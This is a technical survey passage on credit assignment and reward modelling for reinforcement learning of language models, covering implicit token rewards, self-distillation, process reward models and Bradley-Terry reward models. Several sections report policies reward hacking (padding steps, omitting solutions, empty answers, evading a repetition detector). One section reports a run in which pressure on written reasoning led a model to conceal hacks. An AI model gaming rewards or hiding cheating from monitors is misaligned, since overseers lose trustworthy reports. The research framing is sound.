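Rafailov and colleagues showed that a language model trained on human preferences already contains token rewards. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy satisfies

$$
\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = e^{(Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t))/\beta}, \qquad
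Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})
$$

where $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are expected rewards under that policy, including the penalty. Taking the logarithm of the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$
\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)
$$

The left side is easy to compute because it needs only the token's probability under two models. The right side is the original reward, shaped with $V^*$ as the potential. If β is 0.5 and the trained model gives three tokens 3, 0.9 and 1.83 times the probability that the reference model does, their implicit rewards are 0.55, −0.05 and 0.30, which add up to 0.8.

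Comparisons between whole responses can determine rewards for single tokens because a policy's token probabilities must add up to 1 at every point, so a given distribution over whole responses leaves only one way to divide the credit among the tokens. But the identity holds exactly only for a perfectly trained model. It also measures each token against what the best policy would do next, which may be very different from what the current policy would do.

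*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) applied the idea to verified answers. A model learns to predict whether a solution is correct, with the sum of its log-ratios as its score:

$$
P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\right)
$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The trainer supplies only right-or-wrong labels for whole solutions, and the terms of the sum then serve as scores for tokens or steps. On MATH, these implicit scores beat those of the trained step scorers in the comparison, and adding step labels to the training data brought no further improvement.

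*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) introduced PRIME, which uses these scores during reinforcement learning. PRIME keeps updating the implicit reward model on the policy's newest responses and their verified outcomes. The implicit rewards for a response add up to a learned score, which PRIME adds to the verifier's score, so the method isn't strictly potential-based shaping. If the learned score favours some wrong answers, it can change which policy is best. Updating the reward model throughout training limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

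According to the model card *Eurus 2 7B PRIME*, reinforcement learning with PRIME raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on reasoning benchmarks from 32.2% to 48.9%. The resulting model beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. PRIME used 600,000 sampled responses in reinforcement learning and no examples for training a reward model, while the Qwen model's developers used about 2.1 million responses and 618,000 examples. These comparisons measure the whole training recipe, so they don't show how much the token rewards contributed. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only with binary outcomes, and removes that limit by training the implicit model on pairs of better and worse attempts.

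### Changing how credit travels back

More recent methods often leave the reward alone and change the advantages. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) deals with training on several rewards at once. For each reward, it multiplies the response's advantage by a weight for every token:

$$
w_t = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q}
$$

where $q_t$ is the token's relevance to that reward and $\bar q$ is the average relevance over the response. The weights average 1, so the response keeps its total credit. They are also never negative, so a sound token in a failed response still loses probability. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) starts from a reward for each step, gives it to every token in the step, and adds a further share according to the token's measured influence on that reward.

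Shi, Kang and Zhu (2026), in *Let Credit Follow Computation*, changed GAE itself. Ordinary GAE gives later residuals less weight according to their distance alone. Their method, CompPO, uses the policy's attention to decide how much value to pass back at each token:

$$
\delta_t = r_t + \kappa_t V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\kappa_t\,\hat A_{t+1}
$$

The gate $\kappa_t$ is higher when the policy concentrates its attention on a few earlier tokens than when it spreads its attention widely. CompPO also has a small critic that takes the policy's internal states as input, which avoids training a second full-sized network.

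With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and five random seeds, CompPO reached 61.4% on 500 held-out mathematics problems, compared with 53.8% for GRPO. Shi and colleagues tested the gate and the critic separately:

| | Standard critic | Critic reading the policy's states |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gate of 0.61 | 52.6% | 56.4% |
| Gate set by attention | 55.2% | 61.4% |

Shuffling the gates among the tokens lowered the full method's score to 58.7%, and a schedule based only on a token's position gave 59.7%. The attention signal therefore helps, though less than the new critic does. On seven other benchmarks, CompPO averaged 61.7% and GRPO 57.5%, but GRPO's average rose to 60.2% in a single run with larger groups and four times as many responses per update.

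The explanation in the paper's title is harder to accept. Under the paper's settings, the gate cannot exceed about 0.80, so value passed back through 100 tokens shrinks to less than a billionth of its original size, and responses could be up to 16,000 tokens long. An accurate critic would therefore predict almost no value until just before the end. CompPO's gains can't come from carrying the final reward back to distant steps, and Shi and colleagues do not claim that the reward is passed back far without decay. It remains unclear what the advantages of early tokens measure.

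### The model as its own teacher

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response, and a stronger teacher model computes its own next-token probabilities at every point in that response. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives feedback on every token of the student's own writing, and developers use it to train small models and to merge several specialist models into one. The method needs a stronger teacher, which the developers of a leading model don't have.

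On-policy self-distillation makes the model its own teacher by showing it something the student didn't have. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO. It works as follows:

1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt.
2. The environment returns feedback $f$, such as an error message or a failed test. If one of the responses succeeded, the trainer adds it as a sample solution.
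3. The same model reads the prompt and the feedback, and computes next-token probabilities along each original response without writing anything new.
4. The trainer moves the policy towards those probabilities by minimising

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\middle\|\, \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\right)
$$

The bar on $\bar\theta$ means that the trainer holds the teacher fixed during the update, so that the teacher can't reduce the loss by ignoring the feedback. The gradient is that of a policy gradient in which each possible next token $a$ has the advantage

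$$
A_t(a) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t})}
$$

The update raises a token's probability if the feedback makes that token more likely. This also applies to tokens the policy didn't choose, so the update can point towards a correction. In one example, the policy writes a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback tells it to leave out $n$. The advantages are close to zero except where the function sets the end of the range.

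Bayes' rule shows what an ideal teacher would contribute. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the only thing the teacher knows is that the response will succeed, then

$$
\log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)} = \log \frac{Q(s_t,a_t)}{V(s_t)}
$$

In the running example, the chance of success started at 0.5 and went to 0.6 after the first step, 0.2 after the second and 0 after the third. The ideal teacher would give the first step +0.18 and the second −1.10, and would penalise the third without limit because it makes success impossible. The sound first step would become more likely even though the response failed. But a real self-teacher is given one particular solution or error message, so it may score tokens that resemble that solution higher than others that would work just as well.

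Hübotter and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the responses. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was another successful response, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. SDPO's responses were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's.

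Part of SDPO's gain comes from richer feedback rather than finer credit assignment. When Hübotter and colleagues gave every token in a response the same advantage, the average over that response, SDPO still beat GRPO. Separate advantages for each token raised the score further. SDPO also depends on the model being able to use feedback, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training eventually broke down when the teacher was unrestrained. Slowing the teacher's changes raised SDPO's best score from 36.1% to about 50%.

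### What self-distillation optimises

Venkatraman and colleagues object that self-distillation changes the objective. The policy imitates a teacher instead of maximising reward, and the teacher may give high probability to reasoning that the policy can't reproduce without the hidden information. A privileged critic avoids this problem at λ = 1, but it can't use feedback on the response it is assessing, which SDPO learns from. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that their advantages are biased and compare this to bootstrapping, which also adds bias to reduce noise.

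*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the bias matters. The paper first proved that, for a single prompt, imitating an ideal teacher moves the policy in the same direction as the policy gradient. The ideal teacher is the current policy with successful responses made more likely, so whether self-distillation works depends on how closely the real teacher resembles the ideal one.

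They also noticed that the original programming test used the same problems for training and evaluation, with only some of the unit tests held back. They divided the problems into separate halves and trained for 200 steps with four random seeds. On the unseen problems, scores changed by these amounts:

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 |

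SDPO learned the training problems faster at first. It led GRPO at 80 steps, where the original comparison ended, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models after about 160. The science results were similar. After 200 steps, the two methods had almost the same average accuracy in the subjects they trained on. Training with SDPO on one science subject lowered accuracy in the other areas by 7 to 17 points, while training with GRPO raised it slightly.

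Adhinarta and colleagues then examined OPSD, a related method in which the teacher sees a reference solution and has its thinking mode on, while the student answers directly. Training raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model's direct answers on competition mathematics from 19.3% to 33.1%. Accuracy reached 33.2% when the teacher saw the solution to a different problem, and 44.6% when it saw no solution. The student was learning to think at length before answering, and the reference solution contributed nothing.

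Finally, they compared the methods' gradients at the start of training. SDPO's gradient hardly varied between random seeds, but on Qwen3-8B it pointed away from the direction that would raise reward on unseen programming problems, with a cosine similarity of −0.17. GRPO's gradient was much noisier but had a similarity of +0.12. Hübotter and colleagues had described this tradeoff of lower variance for more bias, which was a bad one here. The measure is a limited guide to longer training, since OPSD's scores rose on unseen mathematics problems even though its gradient also pointed away from the policy gradient there.

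Other work suggests that the choice of hidden information matters. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, reports relative losses of up to 17% when models that already reason at length learn from a privileged teacher. It ranks a full worked solution as riskier than error feedback, because the student may memorise the solution. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites evidence that such teachers penalise the tokens with which a model reconsiders its work. A student without the answer may need tokens such as "wait", even though a teacher given the answer does not. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites research showing that finding an error can require written reasoning, and a self-teacher that only assigns probabilities to existing text does none.

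Overfitting matters less when the aim is to solve one particular problem. Hübotter and colleagues also ran SDPO on single programming questions that the original model solved less than 3% of the time in 64 attempts. GRPO can't learn from such a question until an attempt succeeds, but SDPO can learn from the error messages. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to have the same chance of finding a solution.

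## Scoring each reasoning step

A process reward model is a network trained to score each step of a response instead of only its end. A good one would penalize two sign errors that cancel out, even though a check of the final answer would reward them. In a failed response, it can give the wrong step a low score without penalizing the correct ones. It also provides some guidance on problems where every attempt fails, when comparing the attempts' final-answer rewards provides none.

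In 2023, OpenAI researchers found that a model scoring every step was better at picking the best of many sampled solutions than one scoring only outcomes. Step scores were less successful as a training reward. In late 2024, *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues) reported that automatically labelled process reward models had so far improved reinforcement learning by only 1 to 2% over outcome rewards.

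### Human and automatic labels

OpenAI's team paid people to mark individual steps, which produced PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 labels on solutions to 12,000 problems. Human markers can catch a mistake in a solution even when its final answer is right. But Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, single out the cost of human marking as an obstacle to wider use. The labels also cover only the kinds of text the markers saw. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a reward model on PRM800K and found that it didn't penalise endless repetition, which was missing from its training data.

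Math-Shepherd, also from 2023, replaced the markers with continuations sampled from each step, as in VinePPO. Unlike VinePPO, it uses the success counts as training labels, so the trained reward model can score a new response without sampling continuations. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual labelling rule, which labels a step good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer and bad otherwise.

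This rule can mislabel both bad and good steps. The second step in the running example cuts the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.2, but with 16 continuations it still gets a good label 97% of the time, because at least one continuation succeeds. On a hard problem, a sound step that leaves a 5% chance of success gets a bad label 44% of the time. Sampling more continuations makes the second error less common but the first more common. The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations, because a stronger model can recover from more mistakes.

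OmegaPRM (2024) saves compute by using binary search to find the first error. It samples continuations from the middle of a failed solution. If any succeed, it searches the second half for the error. Otherwise, it searches the first half. A solution of 64 steps needs about six rounds of sampling instead of 64. The search assumes that no continuation can succeed after an error, which is a poor assumption for a policy that corrects its own mistakes.

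Sampling continuations from every step takes a lot of compute, even for short solutions. Xiong and colleagues labelled responses to up to 40,000 problems with 16 continuations per step, which took two weeks on eight A100 GPUs with a 7-billion-parameter model. They had already reduced the average number of steps from 9.9 to 6.8 by teaching the model to split its work by complete units of reasoning instead of at every blank line. For lack of compute, they left out open models that reason at length, which write more than 150 steps when their responses are split at blank lines.

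Rahman and colleagues labelled steps without human markers or reference answers. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct. On 788 steps that the researchers had marked themselves, the majority vote matched their marks 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

They then trained reward models on the labels and tested them on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which the model must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. Models trained on voted labels scored 67.5. Those trained on labels from a checker that was given the reference answer scored 66.4, because the checker tended to approve flawed steps when the final answer was correct and reject sound steps when it was wrong. Voting removes random errors, but not errors the checking model makes every time.

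### What a step score should mean

A human marker usually judges whether a step is correct. A model trained on continuations instead estimates the chance of success after the step. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's quality as this chance. Setlur and colleagues argue for scoring progress, which is how much the step changes the chance of success.

To compare these on the running example, suppose that the third step is a valid calculation from the second step's wrong result:

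| | Correctness | Chance of success | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | correct | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Step 2 | wrong | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Step 3 | correct, given step 2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Correctness and progress both rank the second step lowest, but chance of success ranks the third step lowest because the second had already reduced that chance. Chance of success mixes the quality of a step with the quality of the position it started from. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, one step raises the chance from 10% to 50% and another lowers it from 60% to 55%, so the harmful step gets the higher score.

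Correctness is also an imperfect measure of a step's value for training. A correct step can be useless, and Setlur and colleagues note that a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer.

If progress is measured under the policy being trained, it is simply the advantage, and adding it to the outcome reward doesn't change the direction of the average update. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress under a different model, which they call the prover and write as μ. With $Q^\pi$ as the policy's own chance of success after step $a_k$, the step's effective reward is

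$$
Q^\pi(s_k,a_k) + \alpha A^\mu(s_k,a_k), \qquad A^\mu(s_k,a_k) = V^\mu(s_{k+1}) - V^\mu(s_k)
$$

where α sets the weight on progress. If μ is the policy itself, the average gradient is just 1 + α times the ordinary one. This doesn't make progress under the policy useless, because a good estimate of it can still reduce noise, which is where VinePPO gets its gains.

The prover must be able to tell the policy's good steps from its bad ones. A very weak prover fails from almost everywhere and a very strong one succeeds from almost everywhere, so in both cases most steps show no progress. One way to make a moderately stronger prover is to let the policy try $K$ times and keep a correct answer if there is one. A chance of success $p$ then becomes $1-(1-p)^K$. On the running example, this gives:

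| Progress measured under | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Best of 4 attempts | +0.04 | −0.38 | −0.59 |
| Best of 32 attempts | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.999 |

With 32 attempts, the prover can still recover after the second step, so nearly all the blame falls on the third. Even four attempts are too many for this fairly easy problem, but they help on harder ones. For example, if a step raises the policy's chance of success from 2% to 5%, its progress is 0.03 under the policy and 0.11 under the best of four attempts.

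Setlur and colleagues trained models to predict progress and used them to train Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics. Accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training reached the same accuracy in about a sixth as many iterations. That comparison excludes the continuations needed to label the progress models' training data. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both models, so the gains don't come from copying a stronger model.

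Unlike ordinary reward shaping, the formula credits each step only with its own progress under the prover and leaves out the later changes that would cancel a mistaken bonus. The policy can therefore learn to avoid an approach that it could finish but the prover could not, so the paper's guarantee of improvement weakens when the steps that are good for the prover differ from those that are good for the policy.

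### Adding up the scores

Standard reinforcement learning credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards, so if harmless steps score positively, a policy can earn more by adding unnecessary ones. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's chance of success as the reward, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. The prover could still solve the problem after each restatement, so each one earned a high score.

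An exact progress score would be zero for a step that only restates earlier ones. But a model trained to score correctness isn't trained to give restatements lower scores, and Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the reward hacking they saw with such models to summing the step scores. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead of the sum. If step $w$ has the lowest score $r_w$, every step up to and including $w$ gets a return of $r_w$, and the steps after it get zero.

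Suppose that a response has three steps with scores of 0.8, −0.6 and 0.4:

| | Score | Return under summation | Return under the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.8 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Step 2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Step 3 | 0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |

If the policy adds five restatements of the question to the start of its response, each scoring 0.8, the sum of the step scores rises from 0.6 to 4.6, but the minimum stays at −0.6.

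In practice, PURE leaves the training code alone and rescales the scores before the code adds them up:

$$
r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i
$$

With $T = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, the lowest score in this example keeps over 99.99% of its size and the others become nearly zero.

The minimum rule loses much of the expected benefit of step scoring because it penalises the sound first step along with the mistake. Cheng and colleagues defend this by arguing that the earlier steps led the policy to the bad one. The rule does not, however, penalise sound steps after the mistake. It also reverses the incentive to pad, since an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

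### Training with PURE

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. They compared the step scores with a verifier and with a combination in which only a tenth of the problems had reference answers. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was as follows:

| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Verifier only | Step scores plus 10% verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
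| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The paper reports an average of 49.3% for step scores alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the five benchmark results average 48.3%, the same as with the verifier. Combining step scores with the verifier gave a five-point lead on that model, almost entirely from one competition benchmark, AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5% and the other two methods scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, it led by less than one point. Its leads on the other two models are smaller but more evenly spread. Runs with step scores also matched the verifier's accuracy on MATH in about 30% as many training steps.

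Summation did far worse. Training collapsed at step 25, with or without verified answers, and by step 80 average accuracy was around 30%, well below the starting model's. The policy had learned to write introductory thinking, which scored well, and omit the solution, where it might make mistakes.

The minimum rule delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. The table's results for training with step scores alone come from the best checkpoint, and by training step 270 the policy was giving empty answers or writing things like "Thank you." The reward model scores each step from the text up to that point, so the score could not account for the response ending there. Cheng and colleagues blame this design, but the minimum rule also does little to discourage very short responses, since extra steps can only lower the score.

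In another failure, the policy put its entire solution into a single step because the baseline penalised responses for having more steps. Replacing the baseline fixed the problem.

Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems kept the main run stable. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on step scores, training with those answers also collapsed, at step 365. A few long, repetitive responses had reached the right answer, and within five updates the policy was repeating itself across its responses. Withholding the reward from responses flagged by a repetition detector didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

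Two later methods limit the influence of step scores more strictly. *VeriGate* (2026) uses them only when every response in a group fails the verifier, a case in which GRPO learns nothing, and is otherwise identical to GRPO. It also normalises the scores within the group, so a reward model that scores all the responses too high does no harm, although one that ranks the wrong reasoning highest still does.

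PROGRS, introduced in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), keeps the verifier's result as the main signal. For wrong answers to the same prompt, it subtracts their average step score from each answer's step score. If three wrong answers have step scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their adjustments are +0.3, 0 and −0.3. A wrong answer with fluent reasoning can then receive a higher reward than other wrong answers, but wrong answers as a group get no bonus.

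### Reward models that reason before scoring

Early process reward models gave each step a number or a one-word verdict. Newer ones, often called generative process reward models, write an analysis first, which lets them use more computation to find mistakes.

Xiong and colleagues trained their judge, StepWiser, by reinforcement learning. It reads the problem, the earlier steps and one new step, then writes its reasoning and gives a verdict. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches a label derived from sampled continuations. In one version, a step is labeled good if the chance of success after it is more than 0.7 times the chance before it. In the running example, the ratios are 1.2, 0.33 and 0, so only the first step is labeled good. The threshold allows small drops, many of which would be sampling noise.

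They removed parts of the method in turn and tested the 7-billion-parameter judges on ProcessBench:

| Judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Immediate verdict, trained by imitation | 35.7 |
| Immediate verdict, trained by reinforcement learning | 47.9 |
| Written reasoning, reinforcement learning, unbalanced labels | 47.9 |
| Written reasoning, reinforcement learning, balanced labels | 60.5 |

Balancing matters because a judge trained mostly on good steps learns to approve almost everything. The labelling rule also matters. The full method scored only 53.8 when a step needed just one successful continuation to be labelled good. A rule based on Setlur and colleagues' effective reward gave the best result, 61.9, but the choice of rule made little difference with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge.

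Xiong and colleagues used the judge to choose training data. For each problem, they sampled several responses, kept the correct ones and trained the policy to imitate the one with the highest average step score. Average accuracy on two mathematics tests rose from 60.1% to 63.0%, compared with 60.9% when they selected by outcome alone. Since the candidate responses all had the right answer, this supports the claim that the reasoning behind a right answer matters. The gain is modest, though, and comes from imitation, not from using step scores as rewards.

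Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter reasoning judge on the voted labels and used it as the reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The trained model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking the answer. Training with a judge that marked each step without giving reasoning produced an average of 44.1%, even though that judge had scored higher on ProcessBench (67.5, against 65.7 for the reasoning judge).

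This is strong evidence that a policy can learn from a judge without reference answers, but it shows little about credit assignment, because the judge went through the steps and then gave one yes-or-no verdict on the whole response, and GRPO applied the result to every token. The policy also benefited indirectly from the 32-billion-parameter model that had labelled the judge's training data, a benefit it could not get from the answer checker. Policies can still game a judge that writes out its reasoning. Rahman and colleagues report that policies exploited their judge, and the researchers give no reward to a response with more than one boxed answer or with text after the answer.

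It is unclear whether such judges need step labels. The judge in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a verdict on every step but is rewarded only for predicting whether the final answer is correct. The paper argues that this encourages the judge to check steps accurately when it can't predict the outcome otherwise. A judge that can solve the problem itself could just compare answers. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, RL-Tango, an earlier 7-billion-parameter judge trained on outcomes alone, scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, well below StepWiser's 61.9, though the two also differed in other ways. PRIME also gets step scores from outcome labels, but computes them from token probabilities instead of written verdicts.

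### Whether scoring reasoning teaches concealment

Developers also read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it is cheating. Training that penalises what the reasoning contains could teach the model to leave out evidence of cheating.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a training run in which the training signal depended partly on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training signal, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. Pressure on the reasoning is therefore the likely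 cause, although this was a small run and not part of any production model.

A process reward model for mathematics scores whether each calculation is right, and a policy that leaves a hard calculation out of its reasoning will often get the answer wrong. By contrast, a policy can take a shortcut without writing about it and lose nothing, so if training penalises mentions of shortcuts, the easiest way to improve the score is to stop mentioning them. This difference depends on what the judge penalises. A policy trained on step scores still has a reason to leave out doubtful steps it doesn't need, such as a guess to be checked later. If the judge also penalised any step that discussed exploiting the tests, the policy would have the same reason to leave out mentions of shortcuts.

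## Reward models that learn a number from comparisons

No credit assignment method can correct the score it starts from, so where no verifier exists, some researchers try to improve the score itself. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diffusion Reward Models* that the quality of the reward model determines whether training improves a policy or ends in reward hacking.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

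A typical reward model is a language model with a final layer that outputs one number instead of word probabilities. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label showing which one a person or another model preferred. Labellers can compare responses without sharing a standard for absolute scores.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability of preference. It gives each response a strength of $e^r$, where $r$ is its score, and assumes that each wins in proportion to its strength:

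$$
P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}
$$

Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which means minimising the negative logarithm of each choice's probability. If $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss for the pair is

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \log\left(1 + e^{r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w)}\right)
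$$

If the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the predicted probability of the observed choice is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$ and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

The gradient pushes the two scores apart with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model ranks opposite to the label therefore have the most influence. This is a problem when the label is wrong, because the gradient then pushes hardest against a correct ranking.

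### What the loss leaves open

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding any amount $c(x)$ to every score for a prompt $x$ doesn't change it. A response that scores 3 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. Group comparison removes this offset by subtracting the group's average score, but a baseline that is the same for all prompts leaves it in as noise.

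The loss also gives little guidance on equally good answers. "Red" and "green" are both correct answers to a request for a colour of the rainbow. With many comparisons between them, the labels would split evenly and the scores would converge, but with only one, the loss pushes the scores apart. GRPO can magnify these small gaps. If four correct answers score 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.07 gives the first an advantage of +1.41 and the last −1.41. The policy then learns an arbitrary preference as strongly as it would learn a real difference in quality. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives them advantages of only +0.1 and −0.1.

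A single score also hides disagreement between people. Wang and colleagues put agreement between annotators on the widely used Anthropic-HH dataset at only about 63%. They cite a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that Bradley-Terry training on such data amounts to a Borda count, which ranks options by how often they win and ignores how strongly people prefer them. Suppose 60% of labellers slightly prefer answer A, and 40% consider it dangerous and strongly prefer B. Bradley-Terry training scores A higher by $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, even if B is better on average.

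Wang and colleagues replace the single score with a distribution. A small diffusion network turns random noise into a possible score for the response, and repeating this many times gives a range of scores. The trainer can use their average, or a more cautious lower estimate when they vary widely. When the researchers compared these scores with repeated human ratings, the scores split into more separate clusters as human disagreement grew. The method is less natural to train on plain pairs, which contain no absolute scores. The researchers have to invent target scores a fixed distance apart, so part of the learned distribution may reflect that choice.

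### How RewardBench 2 tests a reward model

The first RewardBench asked reward models to choose between two responses, and leading models came to score above 90%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, built a harder test with 1,865 prompts in six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | they contain factual errors, often subtle ones |
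| Precise instruction following | 160 | they break a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | they reach the wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | they comply with a request that the model should refuse |
| Focus | 495 | they answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | they are incorrect, while several other answers are correct |

About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. In every domain except Ties, the reward model scores four responses and gets a point only if the one correct response scores highest, so random guessing would score about 25%. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

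Models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. Part of the drop comes from having to choose among four answers instead of two. A model that is right in 90% of two-way comparisons would pick the right answer out of four only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Malik and colleagues also suspect that developers had tuned their models to the first test, because scores on the two versions were less closely correlated for outside models than for the models Malik's team had trained.

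The Ties domain tests the calibration problem directly. A reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and it gets further credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose the correct answers "red" and "green" score 3 and 2.2, and the incorrect answer "brown" scores 1.8. The model meets the first condition but not the second, because green is only 0.4 above brown while red is 0.8 above green.

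In mid-2025, these models led the benchmark's first table:

| Model | Average | Ties | Factuality | Instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 77.2 | 83.4 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 90.9 | 86.7 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 83.2 | 78.5 | 37.2 | 69.9 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 86.2 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 |
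| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 76.1 | 88.3 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 |

The two judges are general language models prompted to rate or compare the answers. The other three are trained reward models. All five performed worst in the precise instructions domain.

### Cleaner and larger preference data

The largest improvement in such a model since then came from its data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, kept 26 million, and trained on those with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

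The process has two stages. In the first, people check a small set of pairs, and the current reward model is tested on them. For each pair the model gets wrong, the process looks up eight similar unchecked pairs. For each pair the model gets right with confidence $p$, the process looks up $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, so a correct prediction with 90% confidence adds only one. Several language models then label the new pairs after reading similar human-labelled examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

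The second stage is automated. It keeps a pair if the label matches the ranking from the best reward model so far, and otherwise uses the language models to decide. A second reward model, trained only on the pairs that people had checked, also filters the pairs.

Liu and colleagues tested the human labelling separately, starting from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0:

| How people labelled the added pairs | Average score |
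|---|---|
| No added pairs | 71.0 |
| They saw only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| They also saw notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| They could also use search engines, run code and consult language models | 74.2 |

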